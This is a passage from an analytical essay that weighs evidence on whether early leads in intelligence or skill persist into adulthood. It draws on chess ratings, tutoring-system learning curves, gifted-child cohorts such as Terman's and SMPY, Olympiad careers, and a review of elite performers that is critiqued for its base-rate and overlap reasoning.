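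Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 chess studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.22 between cognitive ability and skill. For *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.33 among unranked players and only 0.10 among ranked ones. The difference might mean that ability matters less as players gain expertise, but it might also come from age or from how skill was measured. Nearly all the unranked players were children and nearly all the ranked ones adults, and the studies measured the children's skill with chess tests instead of ratings.

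Range restriction may contribute too. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. This could mean that chess attracts able people, that less able players give up, or that playing improves test scores. If many weaker players give up, the ranked players are those who found the game easy enough to continue.

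In a 2007 study of 57 young chess players in England, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found that more intelligent children tended to play better overall, though practice mattered more. Among the 23 best players, whose average IQ was about 133, the more intelligent children played no better and, if anything, worse. They had also practised less than the others in this group.

This result suggests that hard work can make up for a difference in IQ among very bright children, at least at the level a good junior reaches. It isn't evidence that intelligence doesn't help at the top. Children can reach the elite through either ability or practice, so the result may reflect the same selection bias as in the college that admits students for test scores or portfolios.

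*The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues, 2019) had a better design for the question because it followed the ratings of 90 Austrian chess players throughout their careers. Intelligence did not replace practice, but more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of it. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and held off decline better in old age. According to the University of Graz, numerical ability helped most, apparently because it helps players calculate moves, and spatial ability hardly mattered.

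The higher peak is a problem for the 2012 argument, because if intelligence only sped up learning, more able players would reach the same peak sooner. However, Vaci and colleagues couldn't assign people to play more or less, and players who improve tend to keep entering tournaments, so some of the apparent extra benefit from practice may come from improvement leading to more play. Ninety players is also a small sample for separating the effects of age, practice and ability. Even so, this is the best chess evidence on whether a lead lasts, and it favours divergence.

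The evidence from the board game Go is harder to interpret. Among 263 players, the correlation between fluid intelligence and skill at choosing moves was 0.21 for beginners, 0.33 for intermediate players, 0.27 for experts and 0.18 for professionals, and these correlations don't differ reliably. Yet fluid intelligence had no clear relationship with the players' rank at any level.

### Different starts and similar rates

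Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reported a surprising result in 2023 in *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate*. They analysed 1.3 million answers that nearly 7,000 students had given in online courses, educational games and tutoring programs. For each skill they fitted a straight line:

log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The typical student started at 65 percent correct and needed about seven attempts to reach 80 percent. Students differed greatly in starting knowledge but much less in how fast they improved. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80 percent, compared with about 4 for a student at the 75th. For learning rate, a student at the 25th percentile needed about 8 attempts, compared with about 7 at the 75th.

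If this is right, a "fast learner" in these courses is ahead mostly because of a head start. In the fitted model, if two students with typical learning rates start at the 25th and 75th percentiles, the weaker one is always nine attempts behind. They answer 55 and 74 percent of questions correctly at first, and 88 and 94 percent after twenty more attempts. The gap falls from 19 points to 6, but the weaker student goes from making 1.7 times as many mistakes as the stronger one to more than twice as many. This supports convergence in accuracy but undermines the premise that intelligence is mainly learning speed. However, the study didn't measure intelligence, and it covers small skills that a student can learn in an hour or so.

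Other researchers have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, used data from more than 15,000 students of MATHia, a mathematics program sold by their employer, Carnegie Learning. The gap in learning rate varied by topic. Their estimates imply that a student at the 75th percentile learned the areas of composite figures about 4 percent faster than one at the 25th, and the parts of quadrilaterals about 30 percent faster. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analysed 612,000 interactions with a college chemistry course and again found large differences in starting knowledge and small ones in learning rate.

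Critics have attacked how the studies measure learning. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, points out that students usually receive some instruction before the first question. Suppose two students know nothing about fractions, and one understands the lesson at once while the other is lost. The first starts the exercises at 80 percent correct and the second at 40, and the model counts the whole difference as prior knowledge. That would hide the differences in learning speed that are in dispute. Skycak also thinks the published differences in learning rate are bigger than they sound. *Learning Rate Differences Exist*, a post on the same website, says that students at the 75th percentile learn up to twice as fast as those at the 25th, but the typical figures for the 27 datasets imply a ratio nearer to 1.2.

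Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, found a more serious weakness when they refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets and changed only which answers they included. In the 20 datasets where they could compare the results, keeping only each student's first ten attempts at a skill hardly changed the estimated spread in starting knowledge, but typically more than doubled the spread in learning rates. In all nine datasets where they could fit short and long runs of practice separately, the spread in learning rates was larger in the short runs, usually by a factor of three or more.

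The shape of the learning curve probably explains part of this. A straight line fitted to the early attempts is steep, but one fitted to hundreds of attempts is nearly flat, so long runs make everyone's learning look slow and similar. Long runs also supply most of the data. In one online course, 16 percent of the runs contained 80 percent of the answers. Many tutoring programs let students move on once they have mastered a skill, so the fastest learners have the shortest records.

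Lee and colleagues leave open how much learning rates differ, and their shorter samples are no more accurate than the full data. For now, Koedinger's result is good evidence that prior knowledge matters a great deal in online exercises, but weak evidence that people learn at nearly the same speed.

### Careers that stop improving

In some professions, people seem to stop getting better long before they retire. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 assessments of doctors, covering their knowledge, their use of recommended treatments and their patients' health. Doctors who were older or had practised longer did worse on every measure in 32 of the assessments and better on every measure in only one.

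In a 2017 study, Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues examined about 737,000 hospital stays by elderly Americans. After adjustment for differences between patients, 10.8 percent of those treated by doctors under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1 percent of those treated by doctors aged 60 or over. Among doctors who treated many patients, death rates did not vary with the doctor's age.

These studies compare doctors of different ages, who also trained at different times. An older doctor may know all the core knowledge of 1985 and still miss a treatment introduced in 2005. This resembles the model of a field in which knowledge goes out of date, and it suggests that experience alone doesn't keep a doctor's knowledge current.

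Psychotherapy gives cleaner evidence because, in a 2016 study, Simon Goldberg and colleagues followed the same 170 therapists for about five years on average. They measured the recovery of 6,591 patients and found that the therapists' results got very slightly worse on average as they gained experience, although some therapists improved.

Surgeons can keep improving for much longer. In 2007 Andrew Vickers and colleagues studied 7,765 men with prostate cancer whose prostates had been removed by one of 72 surgeons. The estimated chance that the cancer would return within five years was 17.9 percent for patients of a surgeon with 10 earlier operations and 10.7 percent for patients of one with 250. It changed little with further experience. A surgeon who learned twice as fast could therefore have had better results than colleagues for a couple of hundred operations, which may take several years.

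People may plateau while they still have more to learn. Ericsson argued that most professionals stop improving because they reach an acceptable standard, start working by habit and no longer work on their weaknesses. Therapists also find it hard to tell whether a different approach would have helped a patient more. If these are the reasons for the plateau, colleagues draw level because they all stop improving, and someone who kept practising could move ahead again. Daryl Chow and colleagues found in 2015 that therapists who spent more time working alone on their skills had better results, but only 17 therapists had reported how they spent that time.

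## Gifted children followed into adulthood

Prodigies start with a lead of several years over other children. If the 2012 argument is right, most of that lead should be gone by middle age, when everyone else in their field has had decades to learn its core. The best way to check is to identify gifted children early and find out later what became of all of them, but popular belief about prodigies is based more on a few famous lives.

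### The source of "after that, nothing"

The commenter took the line about the superhuman visitor from the second Earth almost word for word from a 1999 edition of The Straight Dope, a newspaper column in which Cecil Adams answered readers' questions. Adams was summarizing the life of William James Sidis, including his flirtation with left-wing causes, his arrest and his silence afterwards. The blogger susanleonita (2008) reposted the whole column in *Why did William Sidis, the world's (2nd) smartest human, achieve so little*.

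In *William James Sidis, The Broken Twig*, Montour (1977) pieced together Sidis's life from newspapers and from people who knew him. Sidis entered Harvard in 1909, aged 11, and a few months later lectured to its mathematical club on four-dimensional bodies. Norbert Wiener, another prodigy, who later founded cybernetics, was in the audience and thought the talk would have done credit to a first- or second-year graduate student. Sidis graduated with honours at 16. He then failed as a mathematics teacher in Texas and left Harvard Law School without a degree. After the 1919 May Day march, a judge sentenced him to a year and a half in jail (Boston Herald, 1919). Sidis won an appeal and withdrew from public life. For the rest of his life he took clerical jobs that needed little thought, and he moved on whenever people found out who he was.

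William James Sidis published a book on the philosophy of science in 1925 and, under a pseudonym, one on collecting streetcar transfers in 1926. In 1937 the New Yorker ran a profile of him, and he sued. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against him in *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation* (1940). The judges called the profile merciless but thought the public still had a legitimate interest in whether he had fulfilled his early promise. He died in 1944, aged 46. Writers often give him an IQ of 250 to 300, but no test supports that figure. Riot IQ's *Who Was William James Sidis?* traces it to family hearsay published two years after his death.

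Sidis gave up mathematics at about 21, so his case gives no evidence that other mathematicians caught up with him, and nobody can say how he would have compared with them at 40. Montour blames a father who used him to advertise a theory of education, parents who gave him little affection, and reporters who wouldn't leave him alone. Any of these could have ended the career of someone who still had plenty to gain from learning more.

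### Prodigies who kept going

Wiener had a similar start, with a domineering father who also believed he had made his son brilliant, and he became one of the important scientists of the century. Adolf Berle's parents raised him using Boris Sidis's methods, and he became an assistant secretary of state under Roosevelt. Montour also described Charles Fefferman, who entered university full-time at 14 and was a full professor at 22. Fefferman won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, a year after the article appeared.

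Montour tried to avoid picking only famous adults by starting from old newspaper reports of children who had skipped grades. But she then traced many of them through biographical directories, which mostly list people who have done well.

Terence Tao is the clearest recent counterexample to Sidis. Fulbright Australia's *Professor Terence Tao FAA, FRS* reports that he scored 760 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American university entrance test, at eight and began university-level courses at nine. MacTutor's *Terence Chi-Shen Tao* records that he won bronze, silver and gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for each country's best school students, between 1986 and 1988. He had a doctorate at 20 and was a full professor at 24, according to UCLA's *Terence Tao*, and he won the Fields Medal at 31. By then, his competitors knew the core of mathematics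 as well as anyone alive.

The cases of Tao and Sidis show that some prodigies fade and others do not, but they cannot show how often each outcome occurs. The list in Nature (2016) of famous people who passed through a Johns Hopkins University centre for talented children, which includes Tao, Mark Zuckerberg and Lady Gaga, cannot show this either. To learn the rates, researchers also need to study the children who did not become famous.

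### Terman's children

Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who developed the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, set out to collect a group of gifted children in 1922. He wanted, among other things, to disprove the saying "early ripe, early rot" (Shurkin, *Terman's Kids*, 1992). His staff searched Californian schools, relying largely on teachers to suggest children to test. They ended up with 1,528 children, nearly all with IQs of at least 135, and researchers followed them into old age.

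In 1954 Terman reported that, by the age of 40, about 800 of the men had together produced 67 books, more than 1,400 scientific and professional articles, and more than 150 patents. He estimated that most such totals were 10 to 30 times what 800 men picked at random would have produced. About half of the women were housewives in midlife. Many careers were closed to women of their generation, so their occupations are weak evidence of their ability.

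The children's lead in test scores lasted too. When they were about 41, many of them took a difficult test of vocabulary and analogies. Towers (1987) reprinted the results in *The Outsiders*.

| Childhood IQ | People tested | Average adult score |
|---|---|---|
| 135–139 | 41 | 114 |
| 140–149 | 344 | 132 |
| 150–159 | 200 | 137 |
| 160–169 | 70 | 146 |
| 170 or more | 48 | 156 |

After thirty years of adult life, the top group was still ahead of the 140s group by a little under one standard deviation of the adult scores. Its lead had probably shrunk since childhood, because an extreme score at age ten partly reflects early maturing and luck on the day of the test.

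William Shockley and Luis Alvarez both took Terman's tests, scored too low to join the study and went on to win Nobel Prizes in physics, while nobody in the study won one. Critics of Terman often cite these cases, which show that a cutoff on one childhood test will miss some outstanding scientists. But they are very little evidence about whether a high IQ helps, because Nobel Prizes are so rare. If one American in a million of that generation won a science Nobel, and Terman's children were a hundred times as likely as average to do so, the expected number of winners among 1,528 children would still be only about 0.15.

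A better argument against the importance of IQ comes from comparing men within the group. Terman and his colleague Melita Oden compared the 150 most successful men with the 150 least successful. The most successful had an average childhood IQ of about 155, and the least successful about 150. The successful men were rated much higher for persistence and self-confidence, and more of them had fathers with degrees. The IQ gap was small partly because of range restriction, since nearly everyone in the study had an IQ of at least 135.

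### Scores above 180

David Henry Feldman, a psychologist who studied prodigies, asked in 1984 whether the highest scorers in Terman's study had done better than the others. He compared 26 people who had scored above 180 with 26 picked at random from the rest. The higher scorers had done somewhat better, but less so than he had expected, and few people in either group had become eminent. Feldman concluded that an IQ of 180 makes academic work easy but isn't a sign of genius in the ordinary sense.

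This looks like diminishing returns at the top, but 52 people are too few to establish it. If 30 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other typically went on to distinguished careers, a comparison this small would detect the difference only about one time in three.

The scores also exaggerate how unusual these children were. Terman's test calculated IQ as

IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

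so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical eighteen-year-old scored 180. On the modern bell-curve scale, only about one person in 20 million would score that high. Terman found 26 such children in a population that Towers puts at a little over 250,000, or about one in 10,000. On a modern scale that is an IQ of roughly 156.

Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist in New York, spent more than twenty years looking for children with IQs above 180 and found twelve. Her main worry was that such children had nobody to talk to. She died in 1939 before finishing her book about them, *Children Above 180 IQ*. The published version describes their childhoods vividly but leaves their careers for later researchers to trace, so it can't show whether their lead lasted.

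### Whether isolation holds very bright people back

The 2012 commenter used this worry to explain disappointing lives, citing thresholds attributed to Towers of about IQ 135 for men and 125 for women. Those thresholds aren't in Towers's essay, *The Outsiders*. Towers adopted Hollingworth's view that an IQ between 125 and 155 is the most favourable range for a successful and well-rounded personality, and that serious isolation begins above it. The closest figures in the essay are the average adult test scores of well-adjusted men and women, 136 and 131, which are raw scores rather than IQs.

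Terman's staff sorted the participants into three groups: satisfactory adjustment, some maladjustment and serious maladjustment. In the early 1950s, 29 percent of the men and 33 percent of the women had some or serious maladjustment. These participants had higher average scores on the adult test. From this difference, Towers calculated that the share of men with some or serious maladjustment rose from 13 percent of the lowest scorers to 45 percent of the highest.

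These percentages are estimates, not counts. Bell curves with the published averages and spreads reproduce the two extremes almost exactly. The underlying correlation between score and maladjustment is only about 0.19, so score accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance in maladjustment. Still, Towers was right that Terman passed over the difference at the extremes too quickly.

Terman's category of "some maladjustment" covered people who felt inferior, tired easily from nerves or behaved oddly, as long as this did not markedly interfere with their lives or achievements. The serious category included anyone who had ever had a breakdown, even if they had recovered, so it was bound to grow as people got older. Terman also noted that many of the most successful men had very high scores. His data give some reason to think that the highest scorers were more troubled than other gifted people,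 but not that they achieved less.

The data also don't show that isolation caused the trouble. Towers admitted this and took the explanation from Hollingworth, who thought that the problem eased with age because adults can seek out people like themselves. Later writers often rely on the same two sources, Hollingworth and Terman. Roedell's *Vulnerabilities of Highly Gifted Children*, for example, cites both for the claim that the risk of unhappiness rises with a child's ability. Towers also wrote for the journal of a society for people with extremely high test scores, and thought such societies mostly attracted those who had failed to find intellectual company elsewhere. Their members would therefore give anyone a gloomy picture of high intelligence.

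Studies of teenagers give the worry some support. Dauber and Benbow (1990) found that modestly gifted adolescents saw themselves as more outgoing and more popular than extremely gifted ones did, and that those with extreme verbal talent fared worst. But this disadvantage doesn't seem to last. In 2020, Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow reported on 1,636 people identified as gifted before age 13, including 220 from the top 1 in 10,000. At about 50, their psychological well-being was above the American average, and it was no lower among those who had finished school early or taken more advanced courses.

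The company gifted children keep appears to matter. The Australian researcher Miraca Gross followed 60 children with IQs of 160 or more, and those who had skipped several grades generally had better friendships and careers as young adults than those who had stayed with their age group. Schools choose which children to move up, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand. Still, if loneliness is the problem, grade skipping is a fairly inexpensive remedy, and the loneliness would not mean that bright people had run out of useful things to learn.

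### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins in 1971. Very able children get nearly everything right on ordinary school tests, so their scores are hard to tell apart. Stanley therefore gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which is designed for students several years older, and their scores covered almost the whole range. The study eventually recruited more than 5,000 people in five groups, including one from the top 1 percent in ability, one from the top half of 1 percent and one from the top 1 in 10,000.

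In 2010 Kimberley Ferriman Robertson and colleagues divided participants from the top 1 percent into quarters by their early scores and compared their accomplishments more than 25 years later. The odds of earning a doctorate, getting a patent, or publishing a scientific article or a literary work were roughly three to five times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom. The top quarter was also more likely to have a very high income, though by a smaller margin. Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow had found the same pattern in 2005 for tenure at a top-50 American university.

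Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Tripling the odds raises a 25 percent probability to 50 percent, but a 2 percent probability to only about 6 percent. So even in the top quarter, most people never patented anything or became professors.

In 2014 Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell published results for 1,650 participants at about age 50, all from the top 1 percent in mathematical reasoning. Among them, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 percent were senior executives at well-known companies. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 scholarly articles and obtained 681 patents. These rates are far above the general population's. A 2025 review in *Science* led by Arne Güllich found that most people who reach the very top of a field weren't outstanding children. The two findings are compatible because ordinary children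 vastly outnumber gifted ones.

In 2013, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow reported on 320 people from the top 1 in 10,000 in ability, 44 percent of whom had doctorates by age 38. A similar programme at Duke University followed 259 equally able children to age 40. Of these, 37 percent had doctorates, 9 percent held patents and 7.5 percent had tenure.

These figures allow a rough check on whether returns to ability diminish.

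| Group | Typical IQ if scores follow a bell curve | Share with a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 100 | about 1% |
| Top 1 in 100 | about 140 | about 25% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (Johns Hopkins) | about 159 | 44% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (Duke) | about 159 | 37% |

Each additional 10 IQ points is associated with a gain of about 6 percentage points between the first two groups and about 10 between the top 1 in 100 and the Johns Hopkins group, so returns rise when measured in percentage points. But the odds multiply by about 2.4 per 10 IQ points over the first range and by only 1.6 over the second, so returns fall when measured in odds. With the Duke figure instead, the gain in percentage points is about the same over both ranges. Whether returns diminish depends on the units and the sample, but returns continue in both samples.

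Extreme ability was less of an apparent advantage in getting tenure. In the Duke group, 4.3 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university, compared with 4.1 percent of the 1,650 people from the top 1 percent. This only hints that the advantage levels off in some careers, because the Duke participants were ten years younger and the best posts are few.

In a 2007 study of 2,409 participants, Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow found that overall childhood scores predicted how much people later achieved, and that the difference between their mathematical and verbal scores predicted the field they achieved it in. Those much stronger in mathematics tended towards patents and science, and those with stronger verbal scores towards novels and the humanities. Two equally able children can therefore end up in fields where they never compete with each other.

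All these people were far above the level where, according to the threshold hypothesis, ability stops mattering, so the differences among them are strong evidence against the hypothesis in its strong form. Locating a bend in the curve near IQ 120 would require samples with people both above and below that score.

### Whether a total can converge

Most of these outcomes are totals, which can hide convergence. Suppose a fast learner publishes two papers a year for ten years while a slower one publishes one, and both then publish one a year. After thirty years the fast learner has 40 papers and the slower one has 30, although they have been equally productive for the last twenty years. Doctorates and patents are similar, since people keep them even if they later slow down.

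Current income and current position are better measures because they can fall. But an early success may have led to the good job, as in the models where gains compound. To show that the ablest people were still more productive at 50, a study would have to compare what each group produced at 50. Judging by a title in the *'SMPY' directory*, an online bibliography of the project, researchers were still seeking support in 2023 for a survey of the participants at 65.

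The tests that Terman's subjects took at 41 avoid this problem because they measured ability at that age. But they measured vocabulary and reasoning with analogies, which aren't the same as professional skill.

### Olympiad scores and later research

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced the later publications and citations of 4,711 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. This group was already extremely select, since each country sends at most six students. Contestants try to solve six problems over two days for a maximum of 42 points.

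Each additional point a contestant scored was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.5 percent more citations. If these gains compound, a contestant who scored 20 points more than another could expect about 1.7 times as many publications and 2.4 times as many citations. Gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments.

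This result counts against the view that everyone who knows the core ends up much the same. Mathematicians who publish research have all learned far more than the contest's syllabus, yet their scores from nine hours of problem-solving at about age 18 still predicted differences in their work years later. The scores partly reflect training, so the study doesn't isolate ability, but it does show that an early lead, whatever its source, tends to persist in a field where open problems keep getting harder.

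Opportunity also mattered. Contestants from low-income countries later published about a third fewer papers than equally high scorers from rich countries and received less than half as many citations. Many of them never became mathematicians.

### Other reasons a lead might last

Children with higher scores often get better schooling, which could explain their later success. Some of the most able get an education tailored to them. *Insights from SMPY's greatest former child prodigies* describes the individual routes that Tao and the mathematician Lenhard Ng took through school. Park, Lubinski and Benbow tested part of this explanation in 2008 by comparing participants with the same level of degree, 1,586 in all. Whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. So more degrees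 don't fully explain the advantage, though people with the same level of degree may have attended very different universities.

Schooling probably has some effect of its own. In another study, the same researchers matched 363 students who had skipped a grade with 657 similar students who hadn't. The grade skippers were more likely to earn advanced degrees in science and technical fields, and they published earlier and had more citations by age 50. Matching can't rule out that the grade skippers were more ambitious. If the effect is real, a one-year head start can still be visible decades later.

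Family background is harder to dismiss as an explanation in Terman's study. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin argued in 1956 that children picked at random from the same kinds of family would have done about as well as Terman's did. Family background can't easily explain the differences within the Johns Hopkins study, where nearly all the participants had parents willing to enter a 12-year-old for a university entrance test. But the parents of the highest scorers may have had more education, money or time, so comparing siblings would be a stronger test.

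Being called gifted might help too. Terman wrote letters of recommendation for his participants, and the Johns Hopkins researchers told children their scores and steered many of them into fast-paced courses. Agarwal and Gaule tested the effect of a label by comparing Olympiad contestants just above and just below the medal cutoffs, who have almost the same ability but get different medals. They found no sign that the better medal itself led to more research.

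Motivation almost certainly matters. In 1992 researchers surveyed 714 graduate students at leading American science departments. Kira McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow found that, 25 years later, those who had become leaders in their fields differed from the others in interests and personality, and that they preferred longer working hours and worked them. Much of the effect of ability had come earlier, when it helped all of them get into those departments.

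*What Makes Musical Prodigies?* (Marion-St-Onge, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 current or former prodigies with 35 other trained musicians. IQ did not distinguish the two groups. By the age of 14, the prodigies had practised for an average of about 4,600 hours, compared with about 2,000 for musicians who had started equally young, although roughly half of the prodigies had practised no more than their peers. By the time of the study, at an average age in the early twenties, the other musicians had nearly caught up, with 11,600 hours of practice to the prodigies' 12,700. The study did not test whether they had also caught up in how well they played.

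## World-class adults traced back to childhood

To find out where the best adults come from, researchers look up how well those adults did when they were young, because following gifted children forwards shows only what becomes of those children. The largest review of this kind, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), combined 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers.

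They concluded that the best young performers and the best adults are different people in nearly 90 percent of cases, and that among the very best adults, those who went furthest had usually made slower progress at first. The second conclusion is more surprising because it suggests that an early lead might be a bad sign.

### Slow starts among the very best

Güllich and colleagues compared the early progress of the world's best adult performers with that of adults just below their level. In sport, they compared 508 world-class athletes with 420 who reached only national class. The world-class athletes had performed worse in their early years and overtook the others later.

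The chess analysis covered players who had been in the world's top ten between April 2015 and March 2024. Those who reached the top three had peak ratings averaging 48 points higher than those who peaked at fourth to tenth. At 14, however, the top-three group had been rated 62 points lower. A player rated 62 points higher is expected to score about 59 percent of the available points in a match, so the early difference was real but modest.

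The chess comparison covers only 15 players in the higher group and 9 in the lower. If ratings at 14 typically varied by about 100 points within each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 62 points or more about one time in seven. The comparison also mixes generations. Older players may have had fewer tournaments and weaker training tools at 14, and a teenager who first reached the top ten near the end of the period may still have been improving.

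In science, one study compared 330 winners of the Nobel Prize in physics or chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won. Over the 28 years before the award or nomination, the winners started with fewer citations than the nominees, relative to others in their field, and finished with more. Because the years are counted back from the prize or nomination, the two groups may have been at different stages of their careers. In a separate German comparison, 45 Nobel laureates took longer to get their first professorship than 307 winners of the country's top science award.

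The best adults had also spread their efforts more widely. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes had, typically two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates had more experience outside their own discipline than other distinguished scientists. Among 911 operas by 59 composers, an opera tended to do better if its composer had already written more music of all kinds, and worse if he had already written many operas of the same genre. In sport, science and music, the differences in breadth were around half a standard deviation. At that size, about 69 percent of the group with more breadth exceed the other group's average, so there are many exceptions.

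Güllich and colleagues offered three explanations:

- Trying several disciplines makes people more likely to find one that suits them (the "search-and-match" hypothesis).
- Varied experience makes people better at learning later on ("enhanced learning capital").
- Less specialised training lowers the risk of burnout, injury or getting stuck in a field they no longer enjoy ("limited risks").

None of these fits the 2012 argument very well. If intelligence were only speed and everyone had the same ceiling, slower learners could catch up with a prodigy but never overtake them. To overtake, they would need a higher ceiling or a learning rate that improves later, or the prodigy would have to stop learning. So even if the slow-start pattern is real, it would mean that some late developers end up clearly better, not that people with the same core knowledge end up much alike.

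### What "90 percent different" means

The review's measure of overlap divides the number of people who belong to both groups by the number who belong to at least one:

overlap = people in both groups ÷ people in either group

Researchers can also calculate it from two percentages. If P is the share of elite juniors who become elite adults, and R is the share of elite adults who had been elite juniors, then

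overlap = 1 ÷ (1/P + 1/R − 1)

In the review's sports data, 18 percent of athletes who competed internationally as juniors later did so as seniors, the open age category for adults. Of the international seniors, 28 percent had competed internationally as juniors. With these rates, the formula gives an overlap of about 12 percent, meaning that about 12 percent of all athletes in the two groups belonged to both. The groups are therefore about 88 percent different.

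The invented example below reproduces these figures for 10,000 young athletes.

| | Become elite seniors | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite juniors | 17 | 78 | 95 |
| Everyone else | 44 | 9,861 | 9,905 |

Of the 61 elite seniors, 17 had been elite juniors. Since 139 people were elite at either age, the overlap is 17 out of 139, or 12 percent. This measure is demanding: even if half of each group belonged to the other, the overlap would be only 33 percent, and a headline writer could call the groups 67 percent different.

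But the same table shows that elite juniors are much more likely than others to become elite seniors. An elite junior has a 17 in 95 chance, compared with 44 in 9,905 for anyone else, so the elite junior's odds are 49 times as high. Güllich and colleagues reported exactly this ratio from seven samples totaling 1.8 million athletes, and they accept that it is compatible with their headline. Most elite seniors come from the other group simply because it is about a hundred times bigger. Alex Dimakis, in a post excerpted on bubbles.town, called the headline an example of the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring the groups' initial sizes.

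We should expect little overlap between top children and top adults even when early performance predicts adult performance well. Suppose the two are jointly normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, which is much stronger than the usual link between ability and job performance. The top 1 percent of children and the top 1 percent of adults would then overlap by about 10 percent, so they would be "90 percent different people". Yet the average child in that top group would grow up to outperform roughly 95 percent of adults.

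### How group sizes limit the overlap

Two groups of different sizes can't overlap completely, even if the relationship between them is perfect. Güllich and colleagues compared children in the top 1 percent on mental tests with adults in the top 5 percent of earners. If all of these children became top earners, the overlap would be 1 divided by 5, or 20 percent, and the groups would still be 80 percent different. If test scores had nothing to do with earnings, 0.05 percent of people would belong to both groups and 5.95 percent to at least one, an overlap of about 0.8 percent.

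| Groups, with approximate share of the population | Reported overlap | Overlap by chance | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best childhood test scores (1%) and top earners (5%) | 1% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Elite-school graduates (1%) and top earners (5%) | 8% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Elite-university graduates (5%) and top earners (5%) | 15% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Best school results (6.7%) and elite-university graduates (5%) | about 10% | 2.9% | 75% |

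The reported 1 percent for bright children is barely above chance, since it implies that about 6 percent of them became top earners, compared with 5 percent of everybody. Because the published figure is rounded, the true share who became top earners could be between 3 and 9 percent. Taken at face value, the reported figure is evidence that very high childhood scores had almost no effect on earnings.

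There are reasons to doubt it, though. The salaries are from people's mid-30s, and about a quarter of those in the top 1 percent earn doctorates, so many had not been working for long. The data on the children come from the Johns Hopkins follow-up, but the source cited for the earners is a US Census Bureau income table. It can't show which high earners had been bright children, so that part of the calculation needs a further estimate. Beautiful Minds' *Rethinking the Origins of Greatness*, an otherwise enthusiastic summary of the review, called these stand-ins for early and late performance "dubious".

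Describing the groups in the other rows as "different people" can be misleading. An overlap of 15 percent between elite-university graduates and top earners means that about 26 percent of the graduates became top earners, five times the rate expected by chance. The last row can't show whether the best pupils at school remained the best later, because graduating from an elite university isn't the same as being one of the best students there.

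In chess, the review followed 77 children who had ranked in the world's top ten for under-14s, and looked back at 26 adults who had been in the senior top ten. Here too, the group sizes limit the possible overlap, to at most 34 percent. The reported overlap of a little over 10 percent is about a third of that maximum and far more than chance would produce, given how many children play chess.

### Why young athletes lose their lead

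The sports figures build on a *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the results of many others. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Successful Juniors and Successful Seniors are Two* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2023) pooled records of 38,383 junior athletes followed forwards and 22,961 senior athletes traced back. The overlap between international juniors and international seniors depended heavily on the juniors' age.

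| Junior age group | Juniors who reached international level as seniors | Seniors who had reached it as juniors | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups below the oldest | 6.0% | 10.3% | 3.9% |
| One group below the oldest | 10.8% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| Oldest (17 to 19 in most sports) | 25.3% | 32.5% | about 17% |

The overlap for the oldest juniors was 32 percent at national level. Of 584 Olympic and world champions, 28 percent had won an international junior title in the oldest age group. Most had not, but so few athletes ever win such a title that 28 percent is strong evidence of continuity.

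Puberty explains part of the pattern. Children who mature early, or who were born early in their age group's year, are bigger and stronger than their rivals, but this advantage shrinks or even reverses by adulthood. This is the clearest real example of a lead that comes from reaching the same point sooner, and it fades as the 2012 argument would predict. It is weak evidence about intellectual fields, which have no equivalent of a fixed adult size.

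Adults also have fewer places at the top. Junior championships take place every year or two in several age groups, while adult careers often last a decade or more. A single senior championship may therefore include medallists from as many as 30 junior championships, and not all of them can win medals again.

Quitting affects the two directions of study differently. Some juniors who quit might have become excellent seniors, so following juniors forwards can understate their promise. Looking back from seniors leaves out the quitters, which tends to make early success look more common among those who start. Combining the two gives a useful count of who was elite at both ages, but doesn't show how the quitters would have done.

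In the bell-curve example, the overlap was only 10 percent even though the correlation was 0.6. The small overlap therefore doesn't support the meta-analysis's further conclusion that junior performance can't be a strong predictor of senior performance.

### How selection can reverse a relationship

A separate objection to the claim about slow starts is that early performance can look harmful in a study of only the elite, even if it helps people in general. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised this possibility soon after the review appeared, and noted that short players seem to do well in the NBA. A short man gets into the league only if he is exceptional in some other way, like the students with lower test scores who got into college on their portfolios.

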